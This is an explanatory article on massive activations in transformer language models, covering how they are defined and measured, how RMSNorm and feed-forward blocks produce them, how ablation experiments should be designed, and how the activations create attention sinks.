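# Massive activations in large language models, and what happens to reasoning when they are removed

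## How a transformer passes numbers from layer to layer

A large language model predicts text by passing long lists of numbers, called activations, through a stack of layers. Almost all activations are small, but a few, which researchers call massive activations, are thousands of times larger than the rest. In Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with about seven billion trained weights, the median activation in a middle layer is about 0.2 and the largest is above 2,000. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that setting four massive activations to zero ruins the model's performance, while doing the same to four activations of median size does no harm.

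That contrast shows that reasoning depends on the large activations in one sense, since a model that cannot produce a sentence cannot work through a problem either. It does not show whether they play a specific role in reasoning, because the model may need them to produce any coherent text. Distinguishing these possibilities requires knowing what the activations do inside the model and what the experiments measure.

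### Tokens, hidden states and channels

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it returns a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the result.

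At each layer, the model represents each token as a vector called its hidden state. In Llama 2 7B, this vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. Each position in the list is called a channel, and the channels are the same for every token and layer. An activation is a single number in a hidden state, identified by its layer, token and channel. A sentence of ten tokens has about 40,000 activations at each layer.

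The model itself is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Each of its layers consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which makes 64 blocks in Llama 2 7B. Every block reads the hidden state, computes an output of the same length and adds that output to what was there before. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step as

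$$\mathbf{h}_{i+1} = \mathbf{h}_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}_i))$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the hidden state that enters block $i$, $F_i$ is whatever the block computes, and RMSNorm is a rescaling step. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, describe the hidden state as a stream that runs up through the model, with each component reading from it and adding back to it. Hence its other name, the residual stream.

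Each block only adds to the numbers it receives, so it can cancel an earlier block's output only by adding a number of the opposite sign. If an early block adds a very large value, such as 2,500, to a channel, that value stays there until a later block subtracts it. Removing the value at the layer where it first appears therefore usually removes it from later layers too.

### Attention and feed-forward blocks

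Attention is the only step at which one token's hidden state can affect another's. The block contains many attention heads that work side by side. Each head multiplies the rescaled hidden state of every token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors per token: a query, a key and a value. To update a given token, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including itself, and divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Later tokens are out of reach. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum:

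$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The head's output for token $i$ is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight $\alpha_{ij}$. Another matrix then combines the outputs of all the heads into a vector of the same length as the hidden state.

With two tokens in view and scores of 2 and 0, the weights come out at about 0.88 and 0.12. A modest lead in the score becomes a large lead in the weight. The weights also always sum to one, so a head has no way of giving zero weight to everything, even when no earlier token is relevant. (During generation the model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache, which saves computing them again.)

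The feed-forward block processes each token separately. In Llama-type models, it multiplies the rescaled hidden state by each of two matrices to get two longer vectors, applies a smooth nonlinear function to one of them, multiplies the two vectors entry by entry, and maps the product back to the original length. After the last block, the model rescales the hidden state once more and multiplies it by a final matrix to get one score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax then turns those scores into probabilities.

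### What one huge number does to the others

The rescaling step in front of each block is easy to overlook, but much of the argument about massive activations turns on it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed it as a cheaper version of an older method, layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the vector. They dropped the subtraction and kept the rescaling, and their models performed about as well while running 7% to 64% faster. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Llama, Mistral and Qwen models all use it. Leaving aside a learned scale for each channel, the formula is

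$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\mathbf{h}) = \sqrt{d}\;\frac{\mathbf{h}}{\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of channels and $\lVert \mathbf{h} \rVert$ is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The formula divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by the square root of $d$. Doubling every entry doesn't change the result, because the length doubles too. The next block therefore receives only the size of each entry relative to the rest.

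A single huge entry makes RMSNorm shrink all the others. Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 channels, all of magnitude 0.2. Its length is 12.8 and the square root of 4,096 is 64, so RMSNorm multiplies every entry by 64/12.8 = 5 and returns values of magnitude 1. If one entry is changed to 2,600, the length becomes about 2,600. RMSNorm then returns about 64 for that entry and about 0.005 for each of the other 4,095, roughly 1/200 of their previous output. The next block therefore receives almost nothing from that token except the large number.

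When an experimenter sets the large entry to zero, the same arithmetic runs in reverse, and the other entries rise from 0.005 back to 1. Changing one number in the hidden state therefore alters every number that the next block reads for that token. The change then affects other tokens through attention, because the altered token now has different keys and values. Zeroing an ordinary entry of 0.2 changes the scale of the rest by only about one part in 8,000. Real hidden states are more complicated than this example, and some contain several huge entries at once. Still, removing a large activation would change the next block's input far more than removing a small one, even if neither held any information about the text.

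### Three ways to test a model

Whether a damaged model has lost its reasoning depends on what one asks it to do. The most basic measure is perplexity, which records how badly the model predicts a text that somebody else wrote. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor scores 1. A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten would score 10. Llama 2 7B scores 5.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in the measurements of Sun, Chen and colleagues, which is about as uncertain as a choice among five or six equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary would score 32,000, and a damaged model can do worse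 than that if it is confidently wrong. Perplexity covers spelling, grammar, facts and style all at once, so a moderate rise gives little indication of which ability has suffered.

Multiple-choice tests are closer to reasoning. The evaluator usually counts the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model does not have to write anything. Sun, Chen and colleagues average the scores from five tests. Three offer two answers per question and the other two mostly offer four, so guessing would score about 40%. The intact Llama 2 7B scores 68.95%. A damaged model that scored 40% would be doing no better than guessing, which means it would have lost everything the tests measure.

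The most demanding test is generated reasoning, in which the model writes out its steps and then gives an answer that the evaluator checks. A solution may run to a thousand tokens, each of which becomes input for the next. If every token carried a 0.1% risk of an error that ruins the solution, only about 37% of thousand-token solutions would survive. Models sometimes correct earlier errors, so this figure is too low, but slight damage that barely changes perplexity might still ruin a long solution. A damaged model can also fail in ways that are impossible on a multiple-choice test, such as repeating a phrase until it reaches the length limit, and guessing rarely works when the answer can be any number. A fall from 60% to zero in generated reasoning may therefore reflect no more damage than a fall from 69% to 40% in multiple choice. A steeper drop on the reasoning test is, on its own, weak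 evidence that an intervention damaged reasoning in particular.

### Ablation as an experiment on cause

Researchers find out what a part of a model does by changing it and watching the output, which is called ablation. The course slides *NLP1 Intro to Interpretability 2025* (2025) give the example of a sentence about a war that lasted from 1732 to 17-something. The model gives the ending "35" a probability of 0.40, but this falls to 0.15 when the experimenter multiplies one component's output by zero, so the component contributed to the prediction. Observing that the component was active would not have been enough to show this, because a part can be active without affecting the output.

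The effect of removing an activation depends on what replaces it. Zero ablation sets the chosen activations to zero and lets the rest of the computation run, but zero is a very unusual value for a channel that has stayed near 2,500 on every text the model has processed. Mean ablation uses the average over many inputs instead, which keeps the activation's usual size and removes only the variation between inputs. Clamping forces activations to a chosen value or holds them below a ceiling, so zero and mean ablation are both special cases of it.

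An ablation also needs a comparison, since removing almost anything might do some harm. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares mean ablations of attention heads that seemed to have particular roles in logic problems with ablations of heads that had no such role. In the Qwen3 models, ablating the first group did far more harm. In Mistral, accuracy fell sharply in both cases, so the drop from ablating the first group is not good evidence that those heads matter specifically for logic.

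To test whether a part is specific to reasoning, a researcher needs a second task as well as a random control. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), zeroing a chosen set of attention heads cut accuracy on problems with written-out reasoning from 65.63% to zero, against 37.50% for a comparison set that may itself have leaned towards sensitive heads. The same heads also contributed when the model answered directly, without writing any steps, so the drop in accuracy does not show that they are specific to written reasoning.

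### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three kinds of explanation for massive activations. One is that they carry information the model uses in reasoning. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to direct support for this. It measured the length of the whole hidden-state vector in Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. The vectors were longer when a model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered at once, and suppressing the tokens with the longest vectors did more harm than suppressing random tokens. However, these vectors grow in roughly the last quarter of the layers, whereas massive activations appear early, hold steady and shrink near the end, so the two are probably different phenomena.

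*The Tell-Tale Norm* also relies partly on "reasoning features", patterns in the hidden states that an auxiliary network picks out because they are stronger in reasoning text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) gives reason for caution about them. In Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, inserting a few tokens into non-reasoning text raised the average strength of these features from 416.5 to 549.8, close to the 558.3 of real reasoning text.

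Another explanation is that the trained model relies on the large activations as fixed constants. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare them to the bias $b$ in the formula $y = Wx + b$, which is the same for every input $x$. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as largely unchanging across inputs in every model researchers have examined so far. A number that is the same for every question cannot hold information about any particular question, but the calculation may still go wrong without it. Researchers still disagree about the constant's purpose. For example, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues argue in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) that it makes the model's output less sensitive to small disturbances of the input.

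The remaining explanation is that the large activations are by-products of design choices and that a model can do without them. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with altered designs and could suppress the large values without making the models worse at predicting text. Vemula (2026) disagrees in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. He gave small models a separate, protected channel for their output, and a smaller version of the outlier still formed there.

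The last two explanations can both be true, because a finished model may depend on a constant that a differently built model never acquires. Ablation shows what a finished model depends on, but finding out whether models in general need large activations requires training one without them and testing how well it reasons.

The explanations lead to different predictions. If the large values carry information for reasoning, replacing them with their averages should reduce performance, more on reasoning than on ordinary text prediction. If they are constants, the averages should work as well as the originals, but setting the large values to zero should damage everything the model does. If they are by-products, a model that never develops them should reason about as well as one that does.

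## What counts as a massive activation and how it is measured

Testing these predictions requires a rule for choosing which activations to change. Sun, Chen and colleagues call an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude at the same layer. Magnitude ignores sign, so an activation of −1,500 has a magnitude of 1,500. The median covers every channel of every token in the text, so it gives the size of a typical activation at that layer.

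The two conditions exclude different cases. In a model with a median of 0.01, an activation of 10 is 1,000 times the median but far below 100. In a model with a median of 5, an activation of 150 is above 100 but only 30 times the median. The thresholds are not derived from theory. Sun, Chen and colleagues chose them because they picked out the conspicuous values in the models they examined, and they describe the definition as loose.

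### The measurement, step by step

The procedure needs access to the model's internal state but no training:

1. Run a text through the model and record every token's hidden state after each layer, once both of the layer's blocks have added their output.
2. At each layer, rank all the activations by magnitude and find the median.
3. Mark the activations that are above 100 and about 1,000 or more times the median.
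4. Note the layer, token and channel of each one.
5. Repeat with many texts and check whether the same channels and the same kinds of token come up again.

For the last step, Sun, Chen and colleagues used 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each from RedPajama, a public collection of training text. One such sequence gives Llama 2 7B almost 17 million activations per layer, and a few could be large because of something peculiar to that text. Using many sequences guards against this. The values were very stable. The largest activation averaged 2,556.8 in Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 141, and −1,277.5 in Llama 2 13B, with a standard deviation of 14.6.

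The table gives their measurements at one layer of three models. Mixtral 8x7B is an open model from the French company Mistral AI.

| Rank by magnitude | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2,622 | 1,264 | 7,100 |
| 2nd | 1,547 | 781 | 5,296 |
| 3rd | 802 | 51.0 | 1,014.5 |
| 4th | 477.3 | 50.5 | 467.8 |
| 5th | 156.9 | 47.1 | 302.8 |
| 10th | 45.7 | 43.5 | 182.8 |
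| 100th | 10.6 | 16.6 | 90.8 |
| Top 1% begins at | 1.1 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| Top 10% begins at | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Median | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

In Llama 2 7B, the largest activation is about 13,000 times the median and the fourth largest about 2,400 times. The fifth, at 156.9, is borderline because it is above 100 but only some 780 times the median. Sun, Chen and colleagues count four massive activations in this model. The cutoff is clearer in Llama 2 13B, where the second-largest magnitude is 781 and the third is 51. Mixtral has no such gap. Its fifth-largest activation is almost exactly 1,000 times the median and its tenth about 600 times, so anyone who wants to zero Mixtral's massive activations has to choose a cutoff.

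### Layers, channels and tokens

In Llama 2 7B, massive activations appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. They appear at layer 4 in Llama 2 13B and at layer 9 in the 70B version. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the change to individual blocks. In Llama 2 7B, the fourth of 64 blocks adds the large values and the 62nd cancels them. In Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, the 14th of 72 blocks adds them and the 70th and 72nd cancel them.

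Within a model, the channels are the same for every text. They are 1415 and 2533 in Llama 2 7B, 2100 and 4743 in Llama 2 13B, and 2070 and 3398 in Mixtral. Channel numbers are only labels, so they can't be compared across unrelated models. But the older Mistral 7B also has its massive activations in channel 2070, which Sun, Chen and colleagues take as a sign that Mixtral may have started from Mistral 7B's weights.

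The tokens with massive activations vary more from model to model. In Llama 2 7B, they are the first token of the text and the first full stop or newline. Given "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the model has four massive activations, in two channels at "Summer" and two at the first full stop. A text without a full stop or newline has only two. Llama 2 13B has them only at the first token. Mixtral also has them at other punctuation marks and at words that carry little meaning, such as "and" and "of".

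Whether the first token in a text becomes a spike token depends far more on its position than on its meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues put each of the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary at the start of a text, and 31,887 of them became spike tokens. The same tokens rarely did so later in a text. In each of the seven Llama and Qwen models they tested this way, at least 98.4% of the vocabulary became spike tokens when placed first.

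They also found that the affected channels become large together and in nearly fixed proportions. The Llama 2 7B values in the table above fit this pattern, since 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477.3. We would expect such similar ratios if each pair came from the two channels of one token.

### The top 1% is a different set

Some experiments remove or limit a fixed percentage of the largest activations, which is very different from removing only the massive ones. Llama 2 7B has about 40,000 activations per layer for a ten-token text. The top 1% contains about 400 of these, starting at a magnitude of only 1.1, and four of them are massive. For a sequence of 4,096 tokens, the top 1% contains almost 168,000 activations, and still only about four are massive.

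Suppose an experimenter caps every activation in Llama 2 7B at 1.1. The cap nearly eliminates the massive activations, reducing 2,622 to 1.1, but it also shrinks hundreds of values between 1.1 and 157. If the model then fails at arithmetic, the experimenter can't tell which group of activations the task depended on. A better design would cap the four massive activations in one run and the rest of the top 1% in another.

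The two groups also behave differently across texts. Besides the massive activations, Sun, Chen and colleagues tracked a position in Llama 2 7B whose average magnitude was at the edge of the top 1%. Its mean value was −0.14 and its standard deviation 0.6, so it changed sign from text to text. Values like this can hold far more information about a particular text than the nearly constant massive activations can.

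### Objects with similar names

*Outlier features* are channels with large activations at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for them with a criterion that Tim Dettmers and colleagues proposed in 2022. A channel counts if its magnitude exceeds 6 at more than 25% of layers and more than 6% of tokens, in more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 such channels in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which had massive activations. On short texts, a channel with massive activations could meet the token threshold for an outlier feature, because two spike tokens make up 20% of a ten-token sentence but only 0.05% of a 4,096-token sequence.

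Researchers do not always distinguish massive activations from outlier features. Fahradyan and colleagues use "massive activations" for large values that occur at every token in the Pythia, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3 models. By the definitions above, these values seem closer to outlier features, so findings about them may not apply to values that occur at only one or two tokens.

Some outlier channels matter only at the end of the network. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through eight models and looked for last-layer channels whose typical value ranked in the top 1% of all values there. Each model had between 4 and 38. In most of the models, these channels push the prediction towards common words such as "the". Zeroing them in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model cut its next-token accuracy from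 49.9% to 32.2%, while zeroing the same number of random channels changed accuracy by at most 0.1 points in any model. Massive activations have mostly disappeared by the last layer, so this result concerns a different mechanism.

*Massive values* are unusually large entries in the query and key vectors of attention. RMSNorm shrinks massive activations before the model computes queries and keys, so they do not simply carry over into massive values. Sun, Canziani and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the learned scale, no entry in RMSNorm's output can exceed the square root of the number of channels, or 64 in Llama 2 7B. At layer 3 of the same model, Sun, Chen and colleagues saw that the entries in the spike tokens' queries, keys and values varied comparatively little. An experiment that disrupts massive values therefore tests something different from one that removes massive activations,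 even if both hurt the model.

Some *weights* are also unusually important. A model learns its weights in training and applies them to every text, but computes its activations afresh each time. Zeroing a weight therefore changes the calculation at every token, while zeroing an activation directly changes it at only one token and one layer. Important weights and massive activations can still be closely linked. Earlier researchers had found a weight in Llama 2 13B's normalisation step whose removal ruins the model, and Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that it belongs to channel 2100, one of the two channels with massive activations.

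### Where the definition gives unclear answers

The threshold of 100 suits large models better than small ones. Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, measured the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion weights. In the largest model, the top activation was 3,200 times the median. In the smallest, it was only 83 times the median and its value was well below 100, although it stood out from the other values in the same way. They therefore dropped the thresholds and tracked the largest activation at each layer. This measure allows comparisons across model sizes, but it cannot show that a model has no massive activations, because every model has a largest one.

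In other models the large values build up gradually. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* that they grow from layer to layer in Google's Gemma 3 models and rise in several steps in Falcon 2 11B. Gradual growth complicates ablation. In Llama 2 7B, an experimenter can zero the values at layer 2, where they first appear, and they do not reappear. When many layers add to the values, the layer where they cross a threshold is partly arbitrary, and later layers may rebuild some of what was removed.

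Massive activations can also depend on whether the input starts with the special marker that many models are designed to receive. Sun, Chen and colleagues left the marker out of their main measurements and found that adding it didn't change where massive activations appeared in the Llama 2 models they checked. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B only when the marker was present. They also found spike tokens that were ordinary words, such as "polished" and "cold", in two Gemma 3 models and Falcon 7B. They found no massive activations in OLMo 2 7B, from the Allen Institute for AI.

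The ratio can also give odd results, because it depends on the ordinary activations as much as on the large ones. Owen and colleagues trained several versions of a Llama-type model with one billion weights. One version had a maximum of 235 and a median of 0.2, a ratio of about 1,200, so it meets the definition of having massive activations. Another had a maximum of 1,512, about six times as large, but its median was 3.1, so its ratio was below 500 and it does not strictly meet the definition. Owen and colleagues count both versions as having massive activations.

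A graded measure avoids the yes-or-no decision. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, score how far a vector $\mathbf{v}$ with $d$ entries is concentrated in a few of them:

$$R(\mathbf{v}) = \log d + \sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{v_i^2}{\lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2}$$

Each $p_i$ is one entry's share of the vector's squared length. The score is zero if all entries have the same magnitude and $\log d$ if only one entry is non-zero. With 4,096 channels the maximum is about 8.3, and a vector containing only the values 2,622 and 1,547 would score about 7.7. Multiplying the whole vector by ten leaves the score unchanged, so the score suits small and large models equally well but does not measure how large the values are.

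Vector length is a simpler but cruder measure, because it cannot distinguish a few huge entries from many moderate ones. A vector whose only large entries are 2,622 and 1,547 has about the same length, 3,040, as one with 4,096 entries of about 48. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, used length to show that the first token's hidden state in Qwen3 4B grows suddenly at layer 7 and then keeps nearly the same length on different inputs.

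### Models from 2025 and 2026

Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive recent measurements in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*. They ran the same 5,000 texts, about 19.5 million tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and other material, through 24 models and reported massive activations in 20 of them. The table shows eight of the 24 models, with ratios calculated from the published figures.

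| Model | Largest activation | Median within its token | Ratio | Top 10% begins at | Reported as massive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 7,968 | 13.9 | 570 | 1.37 | No |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13,248 | 5.00 | 2,600 | 1.37 | Yes |
| Qwen3 8B | 17,664 | 3.14 | 5,600 | 1.32 | Yes |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 956 | 3.42 | 280 | 5.48 | No |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 167 | 0.225 | 740 | 0.445 | Yes |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,992 | 50.5 | 59 | 2.34 | Yes |
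| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | 31.2 | 22,000 | 316.6 | Yes |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 43,008 | 5.94 | 7,200 | 12.0 | Yes |

The count of 20 is not firm, because Chen and colleagues changed the definition. They compare the largest activation with the median of its own token, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues use the median over all tokens at the layer, so the same model can pass one test and fail the other on the same measurements. Qwen2.5 1.5B fails the newer test with a ratio of about 570. The top 10% of activations at that layer seems to begin at 1.37, so the median over the layer must be lower. By the original definition, the ratio would be above 5,800 and the model would pass easily. Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3.5 27B are among the 20, but their published figures do not reach a ratio of 1,000 within the token.

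The absolute threshold is no more reliable across these models. In Gemma 3 27B, more than a tenth of the activations at the measured layer are above 100, so the threshold excludes very little and the selection depends almost entirely on the ratio. The largest values in this model are more than ten times 65,504, the maximum for the common 16-bit number format float16. Owen and colleagues had to use 32-bit numbers to measure the smaller Gemma 3 models for the same reason.

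Within a family, larger models usually have larger maximum activations, but the differences between families are much greater. Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 3 27B have about the same number of weights, but their maxima in the table differ by a factor of about 4,000. The design of the feed-forward blocks may be one reason. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the feed-forward weights. One such model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, reaches 1,512, compared with 35,328 for the conventional Qwen3 32B. However, Chen and colleagues compared only two such pairs, and the paired models may also have been trained differently.

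Training can also affect the maximum. In Ling-mini, another mixture-of-experts model, it rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. Further training to follow instructions hardly changed the maximum in Qwen2.5 7B, from 13,248 to 13,312, but lowered it in the 32B version from 30,848 to 22,144. The change in the 32B model was mainly in the late layers, and the high values in the middle layers stayed almost the same.

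## How massive activations arise and what they do to attention

When Llama 2 7B processes "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the token "Summer" starts with a hidden state of ordinary size. One early feed-forward block then adds about 2,600 to channel 1415 and about −1,500 to channel 2533, and one late block cancels them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. Sun, Canziani and colleagues call these step-up and step-down blocks.

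Massive activations persist through the middle blocks because those blocks add very little to the affected channels, typically 100 to 1,000 times less than the values already there. When Fahradyan and colleagues replaced the hidden state with each block's output instead of adding the output to it, large values still appeared in early layers but mostly did not reach later ones.

Models differ more in how they cancel the values than in how they add them. Qwen2.5 14B spreads the cancellation over four of its last seven blocks, while Qwen3 14B does it in a single attention block just before the end. One likely reason for the cancellation is that the hidden state is rescaled before the final matrix. If the two large values were still there, the rescaling would shrink everything else in the hidden state, and the model's prediction after "Summer" would hardly depend on the word.

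### How one block produces such large values

The feed-forward block in Llama-type models computes

$$F(\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\tilde{\mathbf{h}}) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\tilde{\mathbf{h}})\big)$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ is the rescaled hidden state and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. SiLU is the smooth function $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which is close to $x$ for large positive $x$ and close to zero for large negative $x$.

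For spike tokens in the step-up block of Llama 2 7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that SiLU leaves its input nearly unchanged. Without SiLU, the block multiplies one linear function of the input by another, so each output channel $k$ is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs:

$$F(\tilde{\mathbf{h}})_k \approx \tilde{\mathbf{h}}^\top S_k\, \tilde{\mathbf{h}}$$

The symmetric matrix $S_k$ depends only on the model's weights. It has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, each with a strength called an eigenvalue. The output is the sum, over all these directions, of the eigenvalue times the squared component of the input along that direction. In the channels that develop massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is far larger than the others. If $\mathbf{s}$ is the corresponding direction, with length 1, and $\theta$ is the angle between $\mathbf{s}$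 and the input, then

$$F(\tilde{\mathbf{h}})_k \approx \lambda(\mathbf{s}\cdot\tilde{\mathbf{h}})^2 = \lambda\lVert\tilde{\mathbf{h}}\rVert^2\cos^2\theta = \lambda\, d\cos^2\theta$$

The last step holds because RMSNorm, before its learned scale is applied, gives every vector a length of $\sqrt{d}$. In the preprint, the last line of this derivation is $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which appears to be missing the square.

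Because the output grows with the square of the cosine, a few well-aligned tokens get far larger outputs than the rest. With 4,096 channels and $\lambda = 1$, an input with a cosine of 0.1 produces an output of about 41, while an input with eight times the cosine, 0.8, produces about 2,620, which is 64 times as large. A random input produces about 1 on average.

The affected channels share nearly the same direction $\mathbf{s}$ but have different eigenvalues. An input close to $\mathbf{s}$ therefore makes all of them large at once, and the ratio between two channels equals the ratio of their eigenvalues, regardless of how closely the input aligns with $\mathbf{s}$. This explains why the proportions between massive activations are nearly fixed. A negative eigenvalue would also explain the negative value in channel 2533.

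The effect is strong because of a few unusual weights. $W_{\text{down}}$ has some very large entries for the affected channels. The matching rows of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$ point in almost the same direction, so multiplying their outputs is close to squaring one number. In Llama 2 7B, such strong quadratic forms occur only in the step-up and step-down blocks.

A model can develop large values without this kind of block. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-type models with seven billion weights and found a largest activation of 3,818 with the standard design and 3,369 with an older feed-forward design that has no gate. The largest activation was 688 when the feed-forward blocks were purely linear and 637 when extra attention blocks replaced them, and in both cases the values built up over several layers. The quadratic mechanism therefore explains why the values appear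 suddenly, but not why training produces them.

### Why the first token and the full stop trigger it

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is exactly 1 in every head, and the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. Llama models encode position only in the queries and keys, so value vectors don't directly encode a token's position. In the first layer, the first token differs from the same word later in the text only because attention mixes no other tokens into it.

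Training has shaped the early attention blocks so that, for nearly the whole vocabulary, this unmixed output moves the hidden state towards $\mathbf{s}$. These tokens therefore become spike tokens when they are in first position. The exceptions are mainly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input, are still close to their random starting values.

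Full stops and newlines reach a similar state in a different way. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to the learned scale in RMSNorm, which multiplies each channel by its own factor, so the rescaling leaves them longer than other tokens' embeddings. Many early heads then give most of a delimiter's attention to the delimiter itself, whatever came before it. With little mixed in from other tokens, the delimiter passes through nearly the same linear map as a first token and ends up close to $\mathbf{s}$. This can't fully explain Llama 2 7B, where only the first full stop or newline becomes a spike token, even though every full stop has the same embedding.

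Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that training might favour the first token because it is the only one that every other token can attend to, and full stops because they have little meaning to lose when large constants overwrite their hidden states. The delay of a few layers before the overwriting would let other tokens copy whatever meaning the spike token had. These reasons are plausible, but the experiments on the trained models do not test them.

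### From a large value to a constant key

RMSNorm can turn two spike tokens with very different activation sizes into nearly the same vector for the next block, as the four largest activations listed earlier for Llama 2 7B illustrate. Suppose the first token has values of 2,622 and −1,547 in the two affected channels, and the full stop has 802 and −477, less than a third as large. Ignoring the learned scale and the small entries, RMSNorm turns the first pair into 55.1 and −32.5 and the second into 55.0 and −32.7.

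Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this by comparing the directions of spike tokens' hidden states in Llama 2 7B. The directions varied before the step-up block and were almost identical after it.

RMSNorm also removes most of the small variation between texts. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that each of the two largest activations had a standard deviation of 5.5% of its mean. If the two values rise and fall together, as their fixed ratio suggests, RMSNorm divides out their common factor, so very little information about a particular text could pass through them to the next block.

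A nearly constant input gives a nearly constant key. Each head multiplies the rescaled hidden state by its key matrix $W_K$, and only two channels have large entries, so in the example above

$$\mathbf{k}_{\text{spike}} \approx 55\,\mathbf{w}_{1415} - 33\,\mathbf{w}_{2533}$$

where $\mathbf{w}_{1415}$ and $\mathbf{w}_{2533}$ are the rows of $W_K$ for those channels. The keys of ordinary tokens vary with the text, but this combination of two rows stays almost the same. Sun, Canziani and colleagues therefore describe massive activations as implicit parameters, because the model obtains a fixed vector at each head by way of a token rather than by storing it as a weight.

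During training, a head can learn queries that match the spike tokens' fixed key. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and these heads develop an attention sink. In the remaining heads, the queries match ordinary keys at least as well, and attention depends more on the content of the text.

In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that beyond layer 2, most attention scores between ordinary tokens were negative, while scores for the spike tokens, which contain the massive activations, were slightly positive. If a spike token has a score of 2 and each of 100 other tokens has a score of −4, the softmax gives the spike token 80% of the attention. From layer 3 onwards, just after the massive activations appear, most of the model's attention goes to the two spike tokens.

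### What the sink adds to other tokens

A token that attends to a sink also receives the sink's value vector. Sun, Chen and colleagues separated this contribution from the rest of the attention output for token $k$:

$$\mathrm{Attention}_k = \sum_{i \in C} p_i^k \mathbf{v}_i + \sum_{i \notin C} p_i^k \mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $C$ is the set of spike tokens, $p_i^k$ is the attention weight from token $k$ to token $i$, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is the value vector of token $i$. For the sentence about summer and winter, $C$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was almost the same for every token in the sentence, and similar for other texts, so the model in effect adds a constant bias to its attention output.

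This constant is usually small. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen and Yao (2026) found that sink tokens have unusually short value vectors, in line with earlier studies. A head that gives 80% of its attention to a sink therefore adds a small fixed vector and only a fifth of the usual contribution from the rest of the text. This lets the head add very little when no earlier token is relevant, even though its attention weights must sum to one.

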